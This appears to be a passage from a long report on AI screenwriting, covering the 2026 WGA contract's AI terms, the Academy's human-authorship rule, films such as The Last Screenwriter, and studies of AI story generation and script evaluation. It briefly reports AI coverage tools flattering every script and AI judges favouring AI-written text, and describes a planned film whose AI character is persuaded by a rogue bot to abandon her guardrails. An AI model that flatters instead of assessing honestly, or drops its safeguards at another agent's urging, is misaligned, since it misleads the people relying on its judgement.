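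August co-chaired the negotiating committee for the next contract (August, 2026, in *Sidecast*). This time the talks were mainly about the guild's health fund, which was running short of money, and there was no strike. The new MBA runs for four years instead of three, from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It keeps the AI terms from 2023 except for changes to the paragraph about meetings.

WGA (2026), the text of the agreement, requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts for AI training. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The rule applies only if an outside firm pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercial system that is open to the public and generates new material. A studio that trains a private model on its own archive doesn't have to notify the guild. The contract doesn't give the guild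 a veto, promise writers a share, or require notice before the deal.

The guild's web page describes this rule as stronger than it is. It says companies must give written notice "including any remuneration for writers", but the contract mentions payment only as a topic for discussion. The page also says the rule covers finished films and programmes based on the scripts, while the contract refers only to "literary material". The guild warns in its summary of the deal that the contract's wording prevails if the two differ.

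Two other changes in 2026 could affect a deal like the one in 2022, though neither was about AI. The first is a new minimum for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. According to the WGA summary, it starts at $31,500 for a low-budget film and $57,500 for a high-budget one. Reynolds could ask for this rate instead of the ordinary rewrite fee if his contract used the term "page-one rewrite" and GPT-3's draft counted as literary material by Follows and Camargo-Molina.

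The second extends the 2023 rule on guaranteed second steps to writers earning up to 225% of the minimum for a first draft. A producer paying guild minimums could still stop after the treatment, but not after a first draft.

### Too weak or too strict

Most published criticism is that the terms do too little. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes the 2026 deal as light on AI and says it makes licensing only "slightly more onerous". The blogger kriswrites (2023), in *Business Musings*, at first believed the guild had missed its chance to deal with AI's future, because the two sides had agreed only that the law was uncertain and that they would keep meeting. JT Allen, a strike captain, told LAist that the terms were "extraordinarily good" but that the guild and the studios lacked the power to provide some of what writers needed.

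*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), by the labour-relations consultancy LRI, argues that the article protects studios as much as writers and is not necessarily a union victory. This is partly right, because writers need permission to use AI while companies can generate as much text as they like, and the right to refuse AI for copyright reasons protects an asset the company owns. The argument is weaker on money, because the rule that an AI draft cannot reduce a writer's fee costs the studios money, and in May they had offered only annual meetings.

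Before signing any strict rules, the studios argued against them, saying that nobody knew yet what the technology would be good for. Follows also opposed anything that looked like a ban, which he called Luddite. Camargo-Molina wanted writers to take up AI as fast as possible, so that it would become one of their tools and the industry would never divide between writers and AI. For someone with that view, the consent rule is the worst part of the contract, because even a writer who has learned to work well with AI needs permission from the studio's lawyers to use it.

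Some people think the whole argument is about the wrong thing. In *The New WGA Contract Won't Save Us*, a post on aiwritersstudio, a screenwriter who spent most of 2025 making a course on writing scripts with AI, and then dropped it, says that guild writers have about half as many opportunities as they did three years earlier and that only 1,651 screenwriters were working. The screenwriter says the course had been leading people "toward a closed gate", and that good contract terms don't help writers who can't get in. One reader replied that audiences don't care how a film is made, only whether it moves them. Reynolds had said much the same on the podcast about the films he goes to see, but added that as a writer he did care, because it was his job.

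### The Academy's rule

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, has gone further than the guild on one point. Its rules for films released in 2025 said that AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances. On 1 May 2026 it approved stricter rules for films released that year. *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) says screenplays "must be human-authored to be eligible" and allows the Academy to ask film-makers for more information about how they used AI and who the human authors were.

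The Academy's president, Lynette Howell Taylor, said that people had to be "at the center of the creative process" (Euronews, *Oscars new rules announced AI actors and scripts cannot win awards*, 2026). Binns and Thomas (2026) stress in *Most mainstream films already use AI* that the rule does not ban AI. A film with AI in its visual effects can still compete. A screenplay whose writer took some ideas from a chatbot presumably can too, but the announcement does not specify how much AI text a script can contain and still count as human-authored.

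Under the guild's contract, Follows and Camargo-Molina could be the writers of GPT-3's screenplay and receive screen credit and residuals. The script would still clearly be ineligible for an Oscar if the Academy believed what Follows had announced about it.

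## What became of the script, and the AI-written films that followed

The written record of the 2022 deal stops in May 2023 and does not say how it turned out. No treatment, draft or film from it has appeared in public, and it is not clear whether the producer ever ordered a screenplay. Other people have shown AI-written features to audiences. The best documented is *The Last Screenwriter*, which the Swiss director Peter Luisi shot from a ChatGPT script and released free online in July 2024.

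### Where the trail ends

In the first episode of Follows and Camargo-Molina's podcast about the project, Follows said, "We don't know the ending of this yet." The fifth and last episode, *An Update Is Available*, came out on 16 May 2023 and runs for 54 minutes. In their summary of it, they promise an update on their work with GPT-3, recent news about AI and scriptwriting, and their thoughts on the podcast's future, though the episode itself may cover more. The podcast's web page now describes it in the past tense, so the podcast is probably over, but that doesn't mean the contract is.

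The guild's strike was two weeks old when that episode came out. The guild had told its members not to write for struck companies and had warned non-members that it would refuse to admit anyone who did, so a signatory producer would have had trouble getting a writer to produce a first draft that month. Whether this affected the deal is unknown.

Follows's undated teaching profile on Udemy, an online course site, still says he "has a development deal (on WGA terms)" with a working producer. The profile also calls him the co-host of *Authored by AI*, so it probably dates from around 2023, and people often leave such profiles unchanged for years. It describes his interest as using AI to help screenwriters, which fits with his telling Reynolds that he didn't plan to keep using the all-AI method.

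In a 2024 copy of Follows's announcement, the last two comments are unanswered requests for an update. The only addition to the post is a recording of the Future of Film lecture, which the two men gave before they could know how the project would end. The scenes that August saw in the summer of 2022 and thought were bad are still the only part of the project's output that an outsider is known to have described.

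The producer was free to stop after the treatment and had no duty to tell anyone, so this silence is not evidence that the deal failed. Hollywood also pays for many scripts by human writers that never become films, and it rarely announces dropping one.

### The Diary of Sisyphus

"We're trying to write the first feature film using an AI," Camargo-Molina said in that first episode. By the time the episode came out, the Italian director Mateusz Miroslaw Lis had already released a trailer for one, *The Diary of Sisyphus*, in November 2022. The film premiered publicly in Arezzo on 9 November 2023 and opened in selected Italian cinemas in January 2024.

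Lis used GPT-Neo, a free alternative to GPT-3 from the research group EleutherAI. The largest GPT-Neo model had 2.7 billion weights, less than 2% of GPT-3's. The film-makers gave GPT-Neo a synopsis, the plot lines and the scenes they wanted, and it wrote everything except the opening monologue. Follows and Camargo-Molina, by contrast, had set out to leave the story to GPT-3 as well.

That division of labour helps explain how such a small model could supply the text for a feature. Every system of the period struggled to keep a plot together over a hundred pages, and here people had worked out the plot in advance. The subject also helped. The film follows Adam, a student in an existential crisis, through a series of absurd encounters, so a scene that wanders does less damage than it would in a thriller. An Italian review called the result "mechanical poetry" and found it slow and at times surreal.

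### How ChatGPT wrote The Last Screenwriter

Luisi had co-written *Vitus*, Switzerland's Oscar entry for 2007, and was fresh from a hit with the comedy *Bon Schuur Ticino*. He told Hughes (2024), in *‘It was an experiment I couldn’t resist’*, that he had assumed his own job was safe from AI. People always talked about AI assisting humans, he said, and he wondered what would happen "if a human assisted the AI".

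He began by asking ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, for the plot of a feature film in which a screenwriter realises that he is "less good than artificial intelligence in writing". ChatGPT could not produce a whole script at once because its answers were limited in length. The makers explain in *The Screenplay*, on the website for The Last Screenwriter, that they kept feeding its answers back to it. They asked for characters, then a step outline (a numbered list of the story's events), and then each scene in turn.

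Screen Daily published some of the ChatGPT prompts in May 2024. They included requests for 15 characters with a short personality description of each; a backstory for the screenwriter, Jack; and a name and description for "Jack's Wife". Later prompts were requests to expand the outline, add surprising twists and suggest ten things that Jack and the AI system could discuss in depth. The writing took five days, from 18 to 22 December 2023, and Luisi shot the film in January.

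This is much the same sequence as Dramatron's, except that a person does the copying and pasting instead of a program. In one long prompt, Luisi asks ChatGPT to identify the inciting incident, the turning points, the midpoint and the climax. That kind of story theory had been no help to Sharp and Goodwin, but Luisi could just name the parts because ChatGPT had learned from its training text what screenwriting manuals mean by those terms.

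The script came out too short, so the makers went back to ChatGPT three more times for another step outline and for extra scenes and twists, which it then wrote out. They had asked for a 90-minute film, but the finished one lasts 72 minutes.

### What Luisi contributed

The makers say their first prompt was their only creative input as screenwriters. After that, they chose among ChatGPT's scenes and shortened them, but did not rearrange scenes or dialogue or add a word. Much of the trimming removed names, because the characters kept addressing each other as Jack and Sarah. Luisi kept to the same rule on set. In *The Project*, his director's statement, he explains that on any other film he would let actors change a line that didn't work, but here nobody could.

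The published prompts make the claim about a single creative input hard to accept. Telling ChatGPT that an outline "needs more plot twists" is a note from a person who had read the outline and found it lacking. Asking for more conversations between Jack and the machine directs the film towards that relationship. Luisi also regretted typing "he" in the first prompt when he meant "they". This meant the screenwriter had to be a man, so Luisi never found out which sex ChatGPT would have chosen.

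Choosing and cutting scenes does not make Luisi the author of the dialogue. The makers argue that this is ordinary work for a director or editor, and that writers' unions would require someone to have written at least 30% of a script before giving them credit for it. They therefore gave ChatGPT sole credit, and the Swiss Films catalogue entry for *The Last Screenwriter* lists it as "Written by ChatGPT 4.0". The argument justifies the credit well enough, but Follows had promised no human selection at all, and by that standard Luisi's experiment was less strict than the one Follows proposed.

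The Last Screenwriter was far more open, though. The makers published the screenplay and a screenshot of each ChatGPT response used in it, along with the prompt for that response. They concede that someone could fake a screenshot, so they suggest giving ChatGPT the same synopsis, characters and prompt to see whether it writes a comparable scene. The film's *Downloads* page presents this material as a record of the entire process. To judge how much Luisi's taste shaped the film, a reader would also need the scenes he turned down, but the makers mention screenshots only of text they used.

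### Public money and no insurance

Luisi's first applications for funding failed, although nobody told him that AI was the reason. He then turned to two Swiss funds, one federal and one run by the canton of Zurich, that automatically give directors money for their next project based on box-office results. His last film, *Bon Schuur Ticino*, had earned him $745,000 from these funds, and contributions in kind brought the budget to $850,000.

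He cast professional British actors because he found ChatGPT much better in English than in German. Nobody was to make a profit from the film, but he paid the cast and crew as he would on any other, and he used AI only for the script. He wanted to know how good a film written by AI could be, and bad acting or camerawork would have spoiled the test.

Luisi could not get professional indemnity insurance against claims that the film infringed someone's intellectual property. Anyone producing GPT-3's screenplay would probably have had the same difficulty. Luisi could go ahead without insurance because he was giving the film away, but a Hollywood producer who needed a distributor probably could not have.

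### The cancelled premiere

Luisi hired the Prince Charles Cinema in London's Soho for a premiere on 23 June 2024. The manager, who told him that the cinema depended on its reputation, watched the film before agreeing. Luisi also paid for two posts on X, two on Facebook and a newsletter to advertise the film. He told Screen Daily that soon after the first post went out, the cinema rang to say it could no longer advertise the film but would still show it. The next morning it rang again and cancelled, because 160 people had complained overnight. Hughes puts the number of complaints at 200.

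In a statement quoted in the BBC's *London cinema drops AI-written film after backlash*, the cinema blamed the cancellation on "the use of AI in place of a writer". It said it took the booking because Luisi had presented the film as an experiment that would add to the discussion about AI and its negative impact on the arts. Hardly any of the people complaining can have seen the film. They objected because a cinema they liked appeared to support replacing writers with AI, and a good script would not have changed that.

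Some people who replied to the statement praised the cinema's integrity, while others accused it of giving in to a mob. Luisi thought it should not have backed down, but admitted that by then he was "almost happy", because he had begun to worry that people would come to boo. His worry was reasonable, since an audience at the Annecy film festival had booed an AI-made music video earlier that month. The Locarno festival had also declined his film without giving a reason, and Luisi guessed that festivals, too, were afraid of taking the wrong side.

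He held the premiere somewhere else. Sheepshanks (2024) spoke to him the day after the cancellation and found him calm. He told her that he had wanted a discussion, and "we were just hoping it would happen inside the cinema". The film went onto YouTube on 5 July, six days earlier than he had planned.

Luisi did not think computers should write films. He had supported the writers' strike, said the experiment had taken nobody's job but his own, and hoped it would help screenwriters by showing people what was already possible. Many of those who complained objected to the film being made at all.

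### Clichés instead of nonsense

In the film, Jack's producer offers him three times his usual fee for a script written solely with AI. The resulting movie breaks box-office records under Jack's name. He then finds he can't write without the machine, and his wife leaves with their son. Jack smashes the machine with a baseball bat, gets out an old typewriter and wins his family back. In his closing narration, he says "the human touch is irreplaceable".

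Luisi had asked ChatGPT for a story about a writer who is not as good as a machine, but the ending mostly reverses that premise. GPT-3 had also strayed from its premise with the allergic baker, but that was a mistake. ChatGPT's reversal comes where a conventional film would put it, after everything has gone wrong for the hero. ChatGPT could sustain a story from beginning to end, though it was a very familiar one.

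Luisi called the script "scarily good", and his director's statement described it as almost unbelievably good, considering that a computer had written it. Critics made no allowance for that. The Rotten Tomatoes page for *The Last Screenwriter* quotes Kevin Maher of *The Times*, who wrote that ChatGPT "is clearly a moron", but also found the film unintentionally hilarious and thought it deserved to be shown. Listings disagree on whether he gave it one star or two. William Schwartz complained of "humdrum cliches" that seemed to come from other screenplays almost at random.

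Bonnie Milnes, who played the wife, made the most specific criticism, telling Hughes that "Sarah had no character." ChatGPT had made her beautiful and fond of her husband and son, put her at the kitchen sink and given her nothing to talk about except Jack. In the script she also kept walking into the room where he was writing, saying something and walking out again. Luisi was not allowed to change the lines, so he kept her in the room and gave her a laptop, as if she had a job of her own. He and Milnes had to invent a character the script lacked, a smaller task than that of the actors in *Sunspring*, who had needed to invent a plot.

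Cohn had expected the program behind *Sunspring* to write a perfectly average film, and seven years later ChatGPT more or less did. Unlike Goodwin's network, ChatGPT could generate a likely plot and whole scenes to fit it, which led to familiar characters such as the troubled genius's wife.

Two critics' reviews and fewer than 50 audience ratings are not much evidence, and everyone who watched the film knew that an AI had written it. Sheepshanks thought its quality hardly mattered, because she was watching "the first film written by a machine". *The Diary of Sisyphus* has a better claim to being first, because it premiered before Luisi typed his first prompt, though Lis's model had more help with the story. Luisi made the narrower claim to Screen Daily that his was the first known feature script by ChatGPT to reach the screen. Schwartz, by contrast with Sheepshanks, argues in *Is 'The Last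 Screenwriter' Any Good?* that without its topical interest the film is just "a silly modern-art project", and that its value comes from the people who interpreted the script.

Luisi's rules obliged him to film AI material, but film-makers who were free to discard it did so. In *Redefining roles*, Spencer (2025) followed a Bristol visual effects studio, Lux Aeterna, as it developed a short science fiction film called *RENO* in 2023 and 2024. The team began with images from Midjourney, but found that as the pictures became more polished, they fixed the story too early, and it discarded much of what it had. It then asked language models for plots, hoping for one odd detail that might change how it saw its own ideas, but got lists of plots. It also had a model play the film's AI character in conversation. The creative director, Rob Hifle, found the answers funny but thought they lacked the contradictions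 that make a character interesting. Spencer interviewed only two people, both from the same company, but their complaints are close to Milnes's.

### Misaligned

People often use "AI film" to mean a film with AI-generated pictures rather than one written by AI. *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict* (2024), for example, is known as the first feature animated entirely by AI, but that description doesn't indicate who wrote it.

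The most prominent project of this kind is *Misaligned*, which the studio Particle 6 announced on 6 July 2026. It stars Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated "actress" whose appearance had already caused an uproar in Hollywood. According to ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026), she plays an AI being who has no childhood or experience of her own and is persuaded by a rogue bot from the dark web to abandon her guardrails. As she grows more human, she becomes famous and feels ashamed of having been built from the whole of humanity.

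Luisi used AI only for the script and hired people for everything else, whereas Particle 6 is putting AI on the screen and emphasizing the people behind it. Eline van der Velden, the studio's founder, said its tests had shown that AI could support this kind of drama "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time". Considine (2026), in *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character*, reports that traditional film and television professionals will work alongside AI specialists, and that the studio already has a team of more than 30. This suggests that people will write the script, but Considine names no writers, and van der Velden's remarks about storytelling instinct don't rule out help from AI. In July the film was still in early development, so it may not have had a script yet.

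| Project | Model that wrote the script | What people did | Who paid | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 deal | GPT-3 | Wrote the program that prompted it; by their account, chose and edited nothing | A Hollywood producer | Nothing public |
| *The Diary of Sisyphus* | GPT-Neo | Supplied the synopsis, plot lines, desired scenes and opening monologue | An independent production; its director and one of its actors produced it | Yes, in Italian cinemas, January 2024 |
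| *The Last Screenwriter* | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | Supplied the premise, asked for changes, chose and shortened scenes | Mostly Swiss film funds, through Luisi's earlier hit | Yes, free online, July 2024 |
| *Misaligned* | None named | Film-makers and AI specialists work together; no writer named | Particle 6 is producing; backers not named | No, in early development in July 2026 |

Only the 2022 deal had an outside buyer who was paying for the script itself and could back out. Luisi directed his film, co-produced it and typed the prompts, and his funding depended on attendance at his previous film. Lis also produced the film he directed. Each of the two released features was made because its director had decided to film whatever the machine wrote, within limits he had set himself.

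## How well AI writes screenplays now

In blind tests, readers choose between scripts without knowing which one a machine wrote, so the results can show whether they would pick an AI's script, which the finished films can't. In a test of short scripts from July 2026, people preferred the human version a little more than twice as often as the AI's. Other researchers have shown that AI can now keep a story going for the length of a feature, which was the main difficulty in 2022. But the script tests cover only scenes and short episodes, and nobody seems to have published a blind test of a whole AI-written feature.

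### A feature-length story for 31 cents

Because GPT-3 had a short context window, a program in 2022 probably had to carry a long story forward in summaries. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) tested a more reliable way to do this. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote prose stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words from 100 premises, or 50 at the greatest length. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

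Their system starts from a fixed outline and writes one chapter at a time. After each chapter, the model updates a record of where every character is and what they know, along with a list of past events that could matter later. It also keeps a list of promises to the reader, such as a clue or a threatened confrontation, and removes each one only when a chapter fulfills it. A gun hidden on page 10 would stay on that list until somebody fired it, whereas a running summary could lose the gun each time it was rewritten.

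The model can also search earlier chapters and correct them. If a gun turns up on page 80 without any setup, the model could put it in a drawer on page 10. A program that only rewrites the current pages can't do this. The model may only use this tool to fix errors of fact and continuity, not to improve dull scenes.

For comparison, Wan and Chen gave the same outlines to a system that rewrote a summary after every chapter, much like the likely design of a 2022 program. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then looked for contradictions in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story, checking them against everything that came before. These were the results for GPT-5.6 Luna:

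| Length of story in words | Contradictions per 10,000 words, with a summary | Contradictions per 10,000 words, with tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

A summary is good enough for a short story, but tracking works better at about screenplay length and above. The gap was wider for the DeepSeek model, which made 11.8 contradictions with a summary and 7.2 with tracking at 100,000 words.

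The DeepSeek model needed about 100 requests, costing 31 cents, to write a tracked story as long as a screenplay. Extrapolation suggests that Re3, the research system from 2022, would have needed roughly 4,000 requests and tens of dollars. A tracked story of that length would still contain around 15 contradictions, if the rest is like the part the judge examined. That is a lot for a finished script, though producers expect a first draft to need work.

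The fixed outline is a more serious limitation for film. Wan and Chen's system follows a plan well, but it cannot detect halfway through that the plan is wrong, or rework it when a producer's notes change the plot.

### What a larger window does not fix

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge, could read an entire 100,000-word story at once, about five screenplays' worth. But when Wan and Chen asked it to list the contradictions in a whole story, it reported fewer per page as the stories got longer. The rate dropped by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about as much again at 100,000, even though the writing had not improved. Because the judge was leaving out contradictions, they had it examine only the last part of each story.

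An AI model asked for notes on a script can have every page in its context window and still mention only some of the problems.

AI models can now write a long story in one go, though its length is erratic. Asked for 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of the target on 74% of its first attempts, and the DeepSeek model on only 21%. This ability is recent. For *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 prompts to request stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from a range of models. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o stopped after about 1,200 words on average, while GPT-5 averaged about 9,000. OpenAI has since replaced both with better models.

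GPT-5 also contradicted itself least. Most of the models' errors concerned facts and the order of events, and the number of errors rose roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Models made more errors when inventing a story from a minimal premise than when expanding or continuing one. GPT-3's task under the 2022 deal was even harder, because it was given no premise.

The checker in *Lost in Stories* found about one contradiction per eleven GPT-5 stories, while Wan and Chen's found several in each story by the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. The teams used different AI judges and counting methods, so this difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. The figures are useful only for comparing systems within the same study. *ConWriter* (2026) also states that strong commercial models "still suffer from consistency drift" in long stories.

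### Blind tests of short scripts

A script can be consistent and make sense without being enjoyable. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people liked AI-written scripts. They used short dramas, which are series made for phones, with scripts averaging about 2,000 characters per episode, or less than two pages. The AI was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since surpassed with newer models. Five readers compared 15 of its episodes with the human originals without knowing which was which.

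| Reader | Preferred the AI's | Tie | Preferred the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional screenwriter | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Producer of AI short dramas | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| TikTok editor | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Two of the paper's authors | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| All five | 21 | 7 | 47 |

The two authors judged their own system far more harshly than the other judges did. Among the three people who work in short drama, the human scripts won by only 23 to 16. The only professional screenwriter among them preferred the AI's scripts in most cases. She complained that some of the human episodes had "low information density" or failed to end on a hook, and she found more tension in the AI's.

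Readers who preferred the human version mostly blamed the AI's dialogue, calling it "too literary" or "not like real speech". August had similar but stronger complaints about GPT-3's scenes, as did Milnes about ChatGPT's. Dialogue may be the last part of a screenplay that AI learns to write well, because lines that are perfectly grammatical and say exactly what the character means are usually bad.

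The result is limited evidence because it rests on one screenwriter and 15 pairs of episodes, and any two readers agreed on only 52% of their verdicts. The AI also wrote each episode from an outline of the human script, so a person had already invented the story for both versions. Short drama also has its own standards. One rule the system worked out for itself is that something has to grip the viewer every five seconds, such as a scream, a slap or a revealed secret. Under the same rule, subtle character arcs do not work in the form, so a system can do well at short drama while avoiding much of what makes a feature hard to write.

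In an October 2025 study, *Beyond Direct Generation*, Lei, Zong and colleagues had more than 20 Chinese television screenwriters score 32 ordinary television scenes on a 12-point scale. Each scene had a human version and several AI versions. The human versions averaged 9.75, compared with 6.95 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.69 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both AI scores are in the "acceptable" range, meaning a scene works dramatically despite minor flaws. Google and Anthropic have released much stronger models since, so the gap is probably smaller now.

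The best AI score, 8.06, came from an older and weaker model, Alibaba's Qwen-72B, after the researchers had trained it further on novels and screenplays. They also split the writing into two steps. The model expanded an outline into prose that described only what an audience could see and hear, and a second model turned that prose into a script. The base version of Qwen-72B scored 3.43 when used on its own with an ordinary prompt. Like screenwriters, who have long written a treatment before the script, models appear to benefit from working out the story before formatting it.

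In this study too, the AI received an outline, the story so far and character descriptions. Neither study tested whether a model can generate an idea for a film worth making.

### Why nobody has tested a whole feature

The standard tests of AI screenwriting also use fragments. *CML-Bench* (2025) is based on excerpts from 100 classic film scripts. *DramaBench* (2025) has models continue a script that someone else began, and lists as a limitation that it does not evaluate whether a full script is coherent. *RARE* (2026) reviews how researchers evaluate AI scripts, and its example of professionals judging complete scripts is the 2022 Dramatron study.

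The likely reason is cost. Lei and colleagues had 32 scenes in five versions, so with 20 readers they needed at least 3,200 readings. If those had been feature scripts, at an hour and a half each, reading them would have taken about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A smaller test would do, but even ten AI scripts and ten human ones with five readers would take 150 hours of professional time. Yang and colleagues had the same problem in 2022. Paying people to read scripts costs as much now as it did then, even though generating a script now costs only cents.

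A studio could easily afford such a test, and may have run one privately.

### What training on one writer can do

The strongest evidence that AI can beat professional writers comes from prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now long out of date, did the same task. The 28 writers, judging each other's work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the human passages with the AI ones in blind pairs.

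When the models worked from a prompt with examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. Their odds of picking the AI passage for quality were about an eighth of their odds of picking the human one. General readers somewhat preferred the AI's writing.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. The trained writers then chose the AI's passage for quality about 58% of the time, and general readers did so about 70% of the time. A leading AI detector flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, compared with 97% of the prompted ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the trained writers' earlier dislike to clichés, which fine-tuning removed.

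A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports similar figures from the experts, who went from preferring the human writing in 82.7% of cases to preferring the AI's in 62%. In interviews afterwards, the writers said that learning they had preferred the AI's work shook their confidence in their own taste, and some questioned what good writing was.

This tested the Nora Ephron problem, which August raised during the guild's negotiations, on novelists instead of screenwriters. The median cost was $81 per author, including 100,000 words of output. A studio could privately try the same thing with scripts it owns, and it wouldn't have to notify the guild.

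Training a model on one writer's work might not work as well with screenwriters, who usually leave much less text behind. Judging by what the researchers paid, the smallest body of work they used was about 900,000 tokens, equivalent to more than 30 screenplays, and few people have written that many. A studio could combine several writers in one genre, but it would lose the individual voice that seems to have won readers over. The passages were also far too short to need a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote at the time that a model could not automatically sustain quality and plot over thousands of words. Wan and Chen's results have since made that much less certain.

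### Can a model criticise its own script?

The 2022 program depended on GPT-3's ability to identify flaws in its own writing. Recent work gives good reason to doubt that a model can do this reliably, even now.

The first problem is that AI judges tend to favour AI writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and AI models scored human and AI stories on 11 aspects of creativity, without being told which stories were which. The people found the two sets largely indistinguishable, giving the AI stories an edge only on authenticity and elaboration. The AI judges systematically favoured the AI stories, probably because models give higher scores to text that resembles their own output. This bias is a particular problem when a model critiques its own draft. It also casts doubt on the writing scores in Wan and Chen's study, where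 an AI judge gave nearly every system about nine out of ten on long stories.

AI judges are also inconsistent. When Li, Yin and colleagues had a model score short-drama scripts from one to five, the same script could get a two on one run and a four on the next. They replaced the overall scores with narrower questions, such as whether an episode stops in the middle of the action. Two models then agreed on 94% of the answers.

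The researchers' system for improving the scripts suggests how AI can use notes to write better ones. They condensed a professional script into an outline and had Claude rewrite the episode from it. Another copy of the model listed the differences between the new version and the professional one, and a third turned these into general rules for future scripts. The rules included turning emotions into visible actions, such as smashing a cup, and cutting to black on the most shocking line without showing anybody's reaction. Human readers preferred episodes written with these rules to episodes written without them by 49 to 17, with nine ties.

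Notes from an AI improved an AI's scripts, and people confirmed the improvement. But the model giving the notes also had a professional's version of the same episode. When the researchers had the model draw its rules from the professional scripts alone, without first writing its own version, it produced 131 sets of rules instead of 23, and the structure of its episodes did not improve. The model needed to compare its own version with the professional one. GPT-3 had no professional version for comparison in 2022, and neither does a model writing an original screenplay, although rules learned from older scripts may carry over.

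Other developers rely more on choosing among options than on correcting them. *VideoGen Model 1* (2026) describes a system that makes short videos and includes a component called a writers' room. Given an open-ended request, the system proposes six ideas, then five more in each of one or two later rounds. A separate critic scores them against a list of requirements, which for a film include an earned ending, and deducts points for clichés. Only the best two of the 11 or 16 ideas become scripts, and a critic can ask for a revision only once. This fits Yang and colleagues' results with Re3, where choosing helped more than correcting.

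*Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (2025) follows the film industry's way of giving notes more closely. Four AI reviewers read the whole script, others go through it scene by scene, and the program then coordinates the changes. This lets the system raise problems that concern more than one scene, though it still depends on the reviewers being right.

### AI coverage

Hollywood already uses AI for the same sort of judgement. Studios and agencies receive more scripts than their executives can read, so they pay people to write coverage, which summarises a script and assesses whether to pursue it. A producer writing in The Ankler, a Hollywood newsletter, reports using AI to cover about ten scripts a week at a small company. At roughly three hours saved per script, that is around 1,500 hours a year. According to RightsTech's *Hollywood Script Readers Fear AI* (2025), agents and assistants at the talent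 agency WME also use AI, sorting submissions with a program called ScriptSense.

Jason Hallock led a study of AI coverage for the Editors Guild, the union that represents studio script readers, to find out how well AI does their work. On its podcast in October, Variety (2025) discussed recent tests of AI software against professional readers and said the results "only raise more questions."

In *AI Script Coverage*, Calvisi describes giving Google's Gemini several scripts and a prompt based on the coverage he used to write for studios. He now advises screenwriters, so he has a business to protect, but his examples are easy to check. He concluded that Gemini is "way too nice" because it praised every script, including one by a beginner. It also praised the first episode of *Breaking Bad* because it "flawlessly executes a three-act structure", but Vince Gilligan wrote the episode as a teaser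 and four acts.

The *Breaking Bad* mistake probably comes from screenwriting manuals, most of which teach three acts. The note would suit thousands of scripts but is wrong about this one. The praise is a bigger problem, because companies use coverage to turn down most scripts, and a reader who likes everything doesn't help them do that. The summary may still save hours if somebody else makes the decision, which could be how the producer in The Ankler benefits from it.

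Excessive praise would do even more damage in an automatic loop, because a program that asks a model whether the draft is good enough would stop too early. The Black List, which runs a website where writers pay for script evaluations, does not let its readers use AI to do them.

### What professionals do with it

Professional use is hard to measure because the people with the most to say about it often won't give their names. The newest example is Screenburn, a screenwriting program that was about to launch widely in December 2026. *AI-AI-GO!* (Myers, 2026) quotes a Deadline article in which Screenburn's founders said that more than 600 writers and five short-drama studios had used a trial version. They also claimed that a well-known streaming showrunner and an established British production company were users, but could not name either.

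Screenburn asks the writer questions about character, story and format, and uses the answers to lay out a story arc. It also predicts where a script will lose its audience. The AI is optional, and the writer must agree each time before it reads anything. It therefore does far less of the writing than the 2022 program was supposed to.

Myers, a screenwriter for 40 years, was unimpressed. The Writers Guild has 21,000 members, he pointed out, which makes 600 users "a mere pittance". He compared Screenburn to Dramatica, a 1990s program that also built characters from a questionnaire, and argued that people are too contradictory for the method to work. He thought short-drama studios would naturally be drawn to Screenburn, because their stories follow a formula with a cliffhanger every two minutes. Li, Yin and colleagues' test partly supports that last point, since short drama is where a screenwriter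 has preferred an AI's scripts. His objection to the questionnaire is weaker, because writers have always asked themselves such questions and can ignore the program's answers.

Writers' rooms may have gone further with general-purpose models. The Ankler's *Run It Through GPT-5* reports that within days of GPT-5's release in August 2025, writers and showrunners were talking about giving a script a "GPT-5 pass", which meant running it through the model for comments or rewriting. They were reportedly doing so quietly, and some had vowed never to use AI. One attraction was that the model could check continuity across a whole season's scripts. That is a sensible use, because a check that misses an error leaves the writers no worse off than having no check. The article's free opening gives no names or numbers, and GPT-5 is now several versions old.

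In *I Tested Whether Screenwriters Are Using AI Right Now*, the pseudonymous analyst Entertainment Strategy Guy looked for signs of AI writing in scripts from the Black List, an annual selection of film executives' favourite unproduced screenplays. He counted how often 41 words and phrases that AI models overuse, such as "tapestry", "whispers" and "light pools", appeared in scripts from the 2016 to 2020 and 2022 to 2024 lists. He found no increase after ChatGPT came out.

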